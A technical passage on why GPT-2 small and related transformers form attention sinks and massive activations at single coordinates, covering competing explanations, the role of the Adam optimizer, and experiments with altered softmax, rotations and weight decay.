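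The theorem applies only partly to GPT-2 small. After LayerNorm, the vector at the first position nearly satisfies the assumption that it has no content, and the three induction heads do something similar to the task. But the theorem requires an almost perfect zero at ordinary positions, whereas a real head can write small stray amounts there that later blocks ignore. GPT-2 small also has MLPs, LayerNorm and 144 heads, and a single sink would satisfy the version of the theorem for several layers. The proof is a good reason to expect some sinks in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't explain why the first position receives 0.563 of the attention on average across eight blocks.

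### Adding a constant

Sun and colleagues propose that the model uses the sink tokens, which have massive activations, to add a fixed vector, a bias, to the output of attention. They split the output of an attention layer in LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position and similar across prompts.

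This account has a problem in GPT-2 small, whose attention layers already have biases that add a constant. The value bias $b_V$ reaches the output in full at every position, and the layer adds another bias after combining its 12 heads. Unlike these biases, a sink can add a vector in an amount that varies with the attending position. As that amount rises, the other attended positions contribute less.

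Sun and colleagues tested their account by giving each head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, both learned and both independent of the text:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} A_{ij}\,v_j + A_{i*}\,v', \qquad A_{i*} \propto \exp(q_i \cdot k' / 8)$$

Here $A_{i*}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to the extra key, and the softmax runs over the real positions and the extra one. If both vectors have 64 numbers, this adds 18,432 parameters to a model of GPT-2 small's size, about 0.015% of the total.

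They trained three models with nanoGPT, an open reproduction of GPT-2, for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. One was a standard GPT-2, one had a learned sink token in front of every training text, and one had the extra keys and values. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper reports this as perplexity, which would be implausibly low for a model of this kind. It is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.

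The model with extra keys and values had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth, while the other two models had the usual sudden jump. Sun and colleagues also trained three models with other kinds of bias, and massive activations appeared in all of them.

| Change to a GPT-2 trained from scratch | What training could adjust | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing extra | yes |
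| Sink token before every text | the token's embedding | yes |
| Extra key and value in each head | both vectors | no |
| Extra key and value, both zero | nothing extra | yes |
| One extra coordinate in queries and keys | its entry at each position | yes |
| Constant vector added to the output | the vector | yes |

The last variant's failure is unsurprising because the architecture already has a value bias. Adding a constant $v'$ to a head's output is mathematically the same as changing $b_V$, so it gives the model nothing that the published GPT-2 small lacks. The failure also counts against the idea that massive activations exist just to supply a constant.

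The massive activations remained in the variant with a zero key and value, even though it gives each head a place where attention has no effect, which seems to be all that an inactive head requires. One possible reason is that a zero key always scores zero, whatever the query, so a head can increase its attention to the extra position only by lowering the scores of all real positions. With a learned key, the head can change the extra position's score directly through the query. The experiments don't show whether the learned value also matters, because no variant combined a learned key with a zero value.

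Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters apart from the embeddings, and varied the training procedure, data and architecture. They concluded that a sink acts like a key bias, which stores surplus attention and adds little to the values. Their measurements of LLaMA3-8B fit this. From about the third block onwards, the first token's hidden state had a much larger norm than the others, but its keys and values had much smaller norms. It attracted attention because of the small angle between its key and the queries, as in GPT-2 small.

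The short value vectors in GPT-2 small also support this reading. However, the ratio of 19.4 in GPT-2 medium is a median, so the first position's output in half of the heads is relatively longer than that ratio implies, and some of those heads may well add a constant that matters.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding extra keys and values moved the attention sink off the first token, but the model still concentrated its attention in one place. In their plots, averaged over 50 sentences of 30 tokens, most of the attention went to the extra key, which is not part of the text, even in the earliest layers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore overstates the change in the sink when it reports that the extra keys and values eliminated it along with the massive activations. The survey takes this result as confirmation that the sink is a learned bias.

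### Limiting how much positions mix

Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink helps the whole model by slowing over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and repeated mixing can make their vectors more and more alike until the model can hardly distinguish them. Barbero and colleagues argue that this gets worse with depth and text length, and that a sink slows it by making heads inactive.

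The argument rests on an upper bound for how strongly a small change at one position affects the final vector at another. The bound adds up the weights of all the paths by which information could travel between the two positions, one step per layer. A path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it. When the first position takes a share $A_{i0}$ of the attention, the weights on all other positions are multiplied by $1 - A_{i0}$. At GPT-2 small's average of 0.563, each attention step between ordinary positions keeps about 44% of its weight, and a path with three such steps keeps about 8%. The bound leaves out how a change alters the attention weights, so it covers only part of one position's influence on another.

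To check the idea, they changed one word of a text for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect on the other positions through the layers, with and without the marker token at the start. Without the marker, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. This shows that the marker limits mixing in Gemma 7B, but it is weaker evidence that training produced the sink for this reason. If the marker began every training text, removing it gives the model an input unlike anything it has seen, which could by itself make its attention smoother.

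Based on this account, Barbero and colleagues also expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report confirming the first prediction in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves. About 80% of the heads in the largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 405B, had strong sinks. Gu and colleagues compared five model families, including GPT-2, and found that sinks became more common with size only in Pythia.

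#### What this means for a model with 12 blocks

GPT-2 small is shallow, so over-mixing should be a smaller danger there. Li's calculations allow a rough check. Suppose that each position holds a single number $x_i$ and that an attention head replaces it with a weighted average. Because the weights sum to 1, the new number is

$$x_i' = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\,(x_j - x_0)$$

The attention weights on the other positions add up to $1 - A_{i0}$, so a strong sink pulls every position towards $x_0$. If every position gives 0.97 of its attention to the first, then after attention no position can differ from $x_0$ by more than 3% of the largest difference before it.

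In this simplified model, a sink therefore makes the positions more alike. Li averaged GPT-2 small's attention heads within each block, multiplied the resulting patterns together over all 12 blocks, and found that only about 0.0005 of the differences between positions survived, on a scale where skip connections alone would give 1. When each block kept half of a position's own value and took the other half from attention, the figure was 0.41. The skip connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention layer, keep the positions from becoming nearly identical. A sink can protect against mixing only because of them, and because $v_0$ is short enough to add almost nothing to the vector they carry.

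A survival rate of 0.41 suggests that over-mixing is not a serious problem in GPT-2 small. It does not rule out the over-mixing account, because the calculation uses the trained model's attention, which already includes the sinks. The calculation also ignores the value matrices and the MLPs, which can make positions more different again.

Li calls the effect of sinks transient damping. When the same attention pattern acts repeatedly, a difference between positions can grow for a while before it dies out, and Li measures how large that growth can get. The minimum is 1, meaning no growth, and heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 are at that minimum on ordinary text. For comparison, Li shuffled the weights within each row of a head's attention pattern, which keeps them equally concentrated but assigns them to arbitrary positions. In GPT-2 small, 125 of the 144 heads had significantly less growth than their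 shuffled versions. The typical head's growth was similar to that of its shuffled version in blocks 0 to 2, then fell well below it as attention to the first position increased.

The measurements are careful, but the formula above already predicts most of this result. When nearly every row attends to the same position, differences shrink, whatever the reason. Damping therefore describes a sink's effect on the attention pattern but doesn't explain why training produces one. In Li's checkpoints of Pythia-410m, the sink formed before or together with the damping in 202 of 213 heads, which is consistent with the damping following from the sink. Li also reports that neither this measure nor any other summary of a single attention pattern predicts which heads do the most damage when removed.

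Sinks also appear where over-mixing is unlikely to be a concern. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained networks with two attention layers, no MLPs and no position embeddings, on sequences in which position carried no information. Sinks still formed at the first token. When the first few tokens could attend to each other freely, the sink spread over all of them. This suggests that sinks form at the start because a position cannot attend to later ones. The first position is the only one that every other position can attend to, so only it can serve as a sink for the whole text. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the location of massive activations.

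*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives a different account of mixing, in which sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, which carry the local structure of a sentence. It reports that the length of the training texts and the number of dimensions per head have the largest effects on sink strength. Barbero and colleagues also predict an effect of text length, so the text-length result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

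### Benefits of the extreme values themselves

Two recent proposals concern the extreme values more than the attention they attract. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make a network less sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a boundary in its input space and a linear function of its input on the other. A vector with one huge coordinate usually lies far from these boundaries, so a small change does not push it across one, and the network behaves almost linearly around it.

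They tested this in several networks by setting the largest activations to zero. A small GPT trained on Shakespeare predicted 63.5% of tokens correctly before the change and 26.0% after it. The share of predictions that survived an attack on the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations instead left both figures almost unchanged. They also found massive activations in networks without attention, such as one that classifies handwritten digits.

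Networks without attention have massive activations, so a sink cannot be the only cause of extreme values. The zeroing experiment is harder to interpret, because a network that has lost more than half its accuracy may be fragile for many reasons. As in the LLaMA2 experiments, zero is also a value these coordinates never normally take. In GPT-2 small, the mechanism could protect little beyond the first position, since only that position has massive activations. The moderate offsets at other positions might have a similar effect, but they are much smaller.

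The other proposal concerns normalization. The title of a 2026 paper by Zihan Qiu and colleagues calls "outlier-driven rescaling" essential for training transformers. GPT-2 small does have such rescaling, and it keeps the first token's content out of $v_0$. It is less clear that the rescaling is essential, because the model trained with DynamicTanh has none and still formed sinks and predicted text about as well as the standard model.

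### Models without a sink

If softmax creates the need for a sink, models whose attention weights do not have to sum to 1 should work without one. Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, which converts each score to a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every position a weight near zero. These models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, developed no sinks. Guo and colleagues had also found that replacing softmax with ReLU attention removed sinks, which agrees with Ran-Milo's theorem.

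Another option is to keep softmax and add a gate, a learned factor that scales the head's output by an amount that depends on the position. The head still distributes its full attention, but the gate can reduce the resulting output to almost nothing. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues described gated attention as free of attention sinks. Ran-Milo cites it as an exception to the rule that sinks are unavoidable, along with Mamba-type models, which have no softmax attention.

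These results support the inactive-head account more directly than any measurement on GPT-2 small can. A sink disappears when the architecture gives heads another way to write nothing. If the model keeps softmax and has no such alternative, the sink tends to move elsewhere. Ran-Milo predicts that penalizing attention to the first position would make a model form an equivalent sink at a different position, head or layer. The GPT-2 with extra keys is a mild example of a sink moving, since its attention shifted to the new key.

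The account does less to explain how many sinks a model should have. Gu and colleagues varied weight decay in their small Llama-style models. Without it, 15.2% of heads had a sink and the validation loss was 3.72. With weight decay at 0.5, 41.1% had one and the loss was slightly worse, at 3.80. The model with nearly three times as many sinks was no better, so at least some of the attention to the first position in a trained model may reflect how the model was trained more than what the heads need.

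## Why the extremes fall on single coordinates

The vector at the first position of GPT-2 small is nearly constant, and by the rotation argument a constant signal could lie along any direction. After training, however, its extreme values fall on coordinates 138, 378 and 447, so some part of the model or its training must treat coordinates separately.

Elhage and colleagues looked for that part in a 200-million-parameter model built at Anthropic. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors in computer arithmetic, leaving the optimizer as the main remaining candidate. Later experiments support this explanation, though less clearly for the first position than for the others.

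### A test for special coordinates

Elhage and colleagues began by counting outliers, which they defined, following Tim Dettmers, as values with a magnitude above 6. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had such values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. The count depends on the threshold, so they also wanted a measure without one. They chose kurtosis, which for a vector of 768 numbers is

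$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{c}\left(\frac{x_c - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates. The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to extreme values. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis of 766, and one with three equal nonzero coordinates has a kurtosis of 254.

If no coordinate is special, each feature lies along a random direction, and the kurtosis should be 3. Drawing every coordinate independently from the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and rescaling the vector to length 1 gives a random direction, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of such vectors. A feature along a random direction therefore adds a Gaussian number to each coordinate. A hidden state is a sum of many features, and a sum of Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3.

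A kurtosis above 3 shows that some coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, since features whose strengths follow a bell curve would also produce it. In the Anthropic model, the average kurtosis over many tokens was far above 3. It dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues multiplied the same activations by a random rotation.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

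LayerNorm was the first suspected cause. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without LayerNorm's two coordinate-dependent steps. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of its activations was, if anything, higher.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, repeated the comparison with four kinds of model, each of about 130 million parameters. Outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and a normalization that has no learned parameters, and the last of these gave the highest kurtosis. The outliers became much smaller only when they removed the normalization layers and made other changes to keep training stable.

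Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that rounding might be the reason. Computers store a model's numbers with 16 or 32 bits, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses some of the small number's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. The rotation test described earlier is evidence against this idea, because the rotation mixed large and small quantities in every coordinate but changed the loss less than a different random seed does.

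That test covers only the finished model. Gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to change each weight, also differ enormously in size, and rounding could affect them during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with rotations built in.

### Training in scrambled coordinates

In the "shared rotation" model, a fixed random rotation sits between the residual stream and every layer. All attention layers and MLPs work in one set of coordinates, which Elhage and colleagues call the computation basis, and the stream stores the same information in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every connection to the stream has its own random rotation, so no two layers work in the same coordinates. After about a billion training tokens, both models matched the ordinary model's loss.

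| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis just before the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

The outliers appear in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights. They also depend on the layers sharing those coordinates, since a layer working in its own basis produces only a small effect. In GPT-2 small, an early MLP writes the value at coordinate 447, and later heads read it through row 447 of their key matrices. Rotating each layer's basis independently would prevent this interaction.

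If rounding caused the outliers, the scrambled models should have performed worse, but they did not. Elhage and colleagues consider the evidence against rounding strong but not conclusive.

### What Adam does to a gradient

The strongest remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that most developers of language models use. For every single weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

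$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. (The full method also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simpler method, multiplies every gradient by the same $\eta$.

Unlike SGD's step, Adam's step depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by $\eta$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients are about 0.70 and 0.71, and Adam's first step again moves both rotated weights by $\eta$. In the original coordinates, that step moves the first weight by about $1.4\,\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged.

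Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam. They had found no other step in training that depends so strongly on the coordinates, but they had not trained a model without Adam, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

Their result applies to GPT-2 small only by argument. The outliers they studied exceed 6 in dozens of coordinates, whereas GPT-2 small has three coordinates that become extreme at one position, with values up to 3,000. Their average kurtosis is also a poor measure of the first position, which is one of 1,024 in each sequence. The argument holds if OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with Adam or a similar optimizer, as was usual, because the two models have the same symmetry.

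### Training without Adam's scaling

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. SGD plus momentum averages recent gradients but does not rescale each weight's update. Excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive. The effect is large, but the model is very small, and they do not report the first position separately.

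In *From Attention to Activation*, Prannay Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison with models of about 130 million parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2 small. They also designed an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient of each weight matrix, applies Adam's formula to the result, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but applies them in coordinates unrelated to the model's. All the models in the next table use a modified softmax, explained below, that removes the attention sink.

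| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one for the whole vector | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (no averaging of gradients) | one for the whole vector | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | one for the whole vector | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | one for the whole vector | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one for the whole vector | 3.0 | 26.8 |
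| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 380.9 | 26.7 |

RMSProp keeps the division by $\sqrt{v}$ but does not average the gradient, and it still produces clear outliers, so the division alone is enough to cause them. OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity.

In the last two rows, the outliers return when each coordinate has its own normalization gain, even though the optimizer no longer favours any coordinate. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and the outliers remained. Either Adam or separate gains therefore seems to be enough to produce outliers. GPT-2 small has separate gains, including the unusually high ones on coordinate 138, and these could have helped determine which coordinates became special.

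He and colleagues tested SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's formula in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with the architecture of Meta's OPT, switching from Adam to SOAP cut kurtosis, their measure of outliers, from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. Their kurtosis uses the average size of each coordinate over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so its values are not comparable with those in the table. With Adam, lowering the learning rate also reduced the outliers, as did raising $\epsilon$, which weakens the rescaling of individual weights. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalization before each layer and an optimizer that scales each weight separately.

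According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates affects Adam and RMSProp but not gradient descent, momentum, Shampoo or Muon. Muon, used to train newer models such as Kimi K2, rescales whole directions of a weight matrix instead of single weights. Developers who use Muon usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains.

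Evidence on Muon's effect on outliers is thin. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in fine-tuning, the short extra training of a finished model. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. Because earlier training has already fixed the coordinates that fine-tuning starts from, this is weak evidence about how outliers arise. Jungwoo Park and colleagues ran a better test in 2025, replacing Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid special coordinates. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and it did not develop the usual outliers.

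*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters more slowly after a random rotation of its whole parameter space, which mixes weights from different parts of the model. Rotating only the layer outputs did not hurt training. Adam therefore seems to benefit from some of the model's coordinates, but not from those of the residual stream.

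### Changing the optimizer and the softmax separately

The massive activations of GPT-2 small occur at the first position, so the most relevant experiments are those that measure that position by itself. Kaul and colleagues did this while changing the softmax and the optimizer independently. Their modified softmax, which they call softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m=0}^{i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

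The weights can now sum to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. This is equivalent to adding a position with a score of zero and no value vector. In a direct comparison, the first position received 46% of all attention under the standard softmax and 4% under softmax-1.

They trained four versions of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text, using normalization with a single gain and no biases in the feedforward layers.

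| Softmax | Optimizer | Cases where the first position gets the most attention | Kurtosis, first position | Kurtosis, other positions | Largest value, first position | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 52.7% | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 2.4% | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 22.7 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 1.9% | 10 | 7 | 318 | 22.8 |

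A "case" in the third column is one head at one attending position. Perplexity barely changes, and the losses differ by less than 0.02.

Softmax-1 alone removes the sink and most of the difference between the first position and the others. The largest value at the first position falls to 1,134, close to the average of 968 at the other positions, but outliers remain at every position. OrthoAdam alone reduces kurtosis sharply at ordinary positions but only from 515 to 446 at the first, and the sink remains. In larger models with both changes, kurtosis fell to about 3 at every position.

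This is a serious problem for the claim that Adam explains GPT-2 small's massive activations. In the model with the standard softmax and OrthoAdam, neither the normalization nor the optimizer should favour single coordinates, yet the first position still has extreme values on a few of them. Kaul and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may be the unidentified mechanism that Elhage and colleagues allowed for. They could easily have missed its effect in their own experiments, because if they averaged over sequences of 1,024 tokens, a kurtosis of 446 at the first position would have raised the average by less than half a point.

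Adam's scaling therefore explains the outliers at ordinary positions well. At the first position, the attention sink accounts for much of the size of the extremes, but why they fall on single coordinates is still partly unexplained.

### How separate scaling could concentrate a signal

Adam's dependence on the coordinates does not explain why a few of them become extreme. In the example with two weights, Adam spread its step evenly over both. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

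An identity that He and colleagues derive makes the question more precise. Take $n$ hidden states of $d$ coordinates each and scale them so that the average squared value is 1. Let $F_{ij}$ be the sum over all hidden states of coordinate $i$ times coordinate $j$, and let $S_{\alpha\beta}$ be the dot product of hidden states $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Then

$$\sum_{j} F_{jj}^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} F_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} S_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

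The first sum is $n^2 d$ times their version of kurtosis, so it grows when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The right-hand side grows when the hidden states resemble each other. If they are all identical, as they nearly are at the first position of different texts, it reaches $n^2d^2$. The left-hand side can match this total with only one nonzero coordinate, which puts the whole total into the first sum, or with all coordinates the same size, which puts almost all of it into the second.

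The identity shows that a constant signal has to be stored somewhere, but it holds for both arrangements. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that the layer with the most similar hidden states also had the highest kurtosis, and that similarity and kurtosis rose and fell together during training. They note that the argument is not rigorous, because the second sum could absorb the increase.

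*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that an optimizer with a separate scale for each weight builds up the second sum inefficiently, so the signal accumulates in the first. It derives an inequality under which kurtosis is expected to grow no faster with SOAP than with such an optimizer, apart from very small terms. The argument is about image-compression networks, and nobody seems to have checked it at the first position of a language model.

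### Which coordinates, and whether the number is fixed

If the architecture has no preferred coordinates, indices 138, 378 and 447 should be arbitrary results of one training run. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared models trained from different random seeds, which fix the random numbers that training uses, including the starting weights. They listed the three largest coordinates at the sink position in versions of Pythia-410m and in their own 51-million-parameter model.

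| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

No coordinate is common to all the Pythia runs. The two smaller models share coordinate 399, but this is probably a coincidence, since random choice among 512 coordinates would produce such a match about once in 57 tries. The number of coordinates that carry the sink also varied with the seed, from one to three, and so did the layer where the extremes first appeared.

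These differences hardly affect how well the models perform. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of Pythia models retrained from new seeds, found similar accuracy across seeds at each size. The only exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, which both had spikes in their loss.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for GPT-2 small, although the models needed for it exist. Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, but they compared MLP neurons and found that 1 to 5% responded to the same inputs in different models. Calculating each model's effective positional encoding would show whether it also has a few extreme coordinates and at which indices.

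#### How a starting value can decide

One informal analysis of a GPT-2-scale training run tracked coordinate 275 from the first step. The word "the" made up about 3.4% of the training text, and its random initial embedding had a value of −3.7 at that coordinate. This shifted the coordinate's average over the text to −0.22, one of the largest shifts among the 768 coordinates.

In the first training step, only the output table changed. Tokens that often follow "the" received lower entries at coordinate 275, and most other tokens received higher ones. The tokens with lower entries were mostly common. In the second step, the MLPs began to push hidden states towards the tokens that came next. These were also mostly common, so the MLPs pushed coordinate 275 further down. After this step, 98% of the values at the coordinate had moved further in the negative direction, which strengthened the same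 changes in the next step.

Within 600 steps, coordinate 275 roughly estimated how common each word is, much like the frequent-word rule that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer of larger models. Coordinates 573 and 360 developed similar roles, with 360 the largest at the marker that starts each document. Like GPT-2 small, this model ended up with three prominent coordinates, though at different indices. However, the analysis selected them by their average before the output table, not by their size at the first position.

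The starting value alone cannot explain why a single coordinate became extreme. The embedding of "the" started as a random vector, with no coordinate more likely than another to be large. If its entries had a standard deviation of about 1, the −3.7 at coordinate 275 made up less than 2% of its squared length. With an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of coordinates, the same feedback should strengthen the whole vector's direction.

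In a toy model with two coordinates, trained by gradient descent, the learned quantity spread over both coordinates when both started at random. It settled on one only when that one started at a much larger value. The starting weights can therefore decide which coordinate grows, but turning a slight lead into dominance probably requires something that treats coordinates separately, such as Adam.

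In the models that McClendon and colleagues studied, the largest coordinates were settled early in training. The three that were largest at the end of Pythia-410m's 143,000 training steps had been the three largest since about step 4,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

### What decides the size

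Adam helps explain why training kept pushing coordinate 447 up after LayerNorm's output had saturated, even though growth from 2,950 to 3,000 hardly changes attention. Adam's step size depends more on a gradient's consistency than on its size. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 0.001, and Adam changes the weight by the full $\eta$ at every step. If the gradient averages 0.001 but varies with a standard deviation of 1, the average change is a thousand times smaller. The first position's vector is nearly the same in every text, so even a tiny gradient on it could be consistent.

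In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues compared the training signal on the weights that write into a coordinate with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weights grow if the signal is stronger than the decay. They expressed the signal's strength as a growth rate to compare it with Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01. For the large coordinates, the rate from the raw gradients was around 0.0001, far too low to maintain the weights' size. After Adam's scaling it was above 0.01, while for randomly chosen coordinates it stayed near zero. They estimated Adam's scaling from gradients on a separate set of texts, not from the optimizer's own records.

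#### The benefit of a large vector during training

The push may come from how LayerNorm scales gradients. In the backward pass, it shrinks the gradient by the same factor as it shrank the vector in the forward pass, about 108 at the first position of GPT-2 small.

Yihong Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026 that massive activations are useful because of this shrinking. Every later position attends to the first, so the first position collects gradients from all of them, and a long vector there limits the total. When the researchers reduced the gradient that flows back through the value vectors, massive activations became smaller but attention sinks remained, which fits the evidence that a sink does not need extreme values. In their account, massive activations have a purpose that exists only during training and would not be visible in the finished model.

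McClendon and colleagues checked the relationship by deleting large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the account predicts. The test is weak, however, because deleting even the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not changed.

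#### Weight decay and the fall from 3,000 to 1,000

Growth stops when weight decay balances Adam's push. McClendon and colleagues varied the decay coefficient $\lambda$ in their 51-million-parameter model and found that the largest activation peaked at a size roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so doubling the decay lowers the peak to about 71% of its former size. Without decay, the activation had not peaked by the end of the experiment, which is consistent with the larger activations in the 7-billion-parameter model trained without decay.

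They also continued training from a point near the peak. With weight decay switched off, the typical size of the activations kept rising. With decay on and a constant learning rate, it fell by 11%, but the largest activation levelled off. The evidence that decay causes the decline is therefore stronger for the vector as a whole than for its largest coordinate. Shrinking weights did not cause the decline. At the usual decay setting, the weights that write into the largest coordinate grew slightly during the decline but produced less activation, and McClendon and colleagues could not identify why.

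Continued training cut GPT-2 small's largest value from about 3,000 to about 1,000. One possible cause is that this training started with Adam's running averages reset. Another is that it used a different learning rate or weight decay from OpenAI's, which would move the value towards a new balance. If the $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ rule applied here, a threefold fall would need about nine times as much weight decay, so a change in decay alone is unlikely to explain the fall unless the two settings were very different. Continuing the training twice, once with the running averages restored and once without, would separate these causes, but this would require OpenAI's original optimizer state.

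#### From many large coordinates to a few

Early in training, many coordinates are large at the sink position, and most of them fade later. In Pythia-410m, the share of the first vector's squared length held by its three largest coordinates rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. By then, with the coordinates ranked by size, the largest drop from one to the next was a factor of about 17. In the 51-million-parameter model, which had far less training, the sizes still decreased gradually. GPT-2 small resembles the fully trained Pythia, since its three coordinates are far larger than all others in the effective positional encoding.

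When one outlier coordinate is deleted, the others partly compensate for it. At training step 16,000, deleting one of Pythia-410m's three outlier coordinates lowered attention to the first position by 0.004 to 0.015. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Deleting outlier coordinates from GPT-2 large produced the same pattern.

McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which coordinates survive. Adam pushed about as strongly on coordinates that later collapsed as on those that lasted. In the smaller Pythia models, the number of surviving coordinates was unrelated to how much attention the sink received, so a stronger sink does not seem to require more coordinates.

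## How a few coordinates distort cosine similarity and distance

Researchers often compare the directions of a model's internal vectors to find out which words it treats as alike. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, did this for GPT-2 and two other models. In GPT-2's last layer, any two words picked at random had a cosine similarity of almost 1. The average was about 0.6 in hidden states 2 to 8, then rose steeply up to hidden state 12.

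The average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors is the standard measure of anisotropy. It is near 0 when the vectors point in all directions equally and near 1 when they all lie in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh's figures suggest that GPT-2's word vectors all lie in such a cone. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that most of this anisotropy comes from three of the 768 coordinates.

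### Cosine similarity, one coordinate at a time

The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is one too:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{d=1}^{768} \frac{u_d\, v_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each term is the contribution of one coordinate. Averaging it over $n$ random pairs of tokens gives the coordinate's mean contribution $C_d$, and the 768 means add up to the anisotropy $A$:

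$$C_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,v)} \frac{u_d\, v_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad A = \sum_{d=1}^{768} C_d$$

If every coordinate mattered equally, each would supply about 0.13% of $A$.

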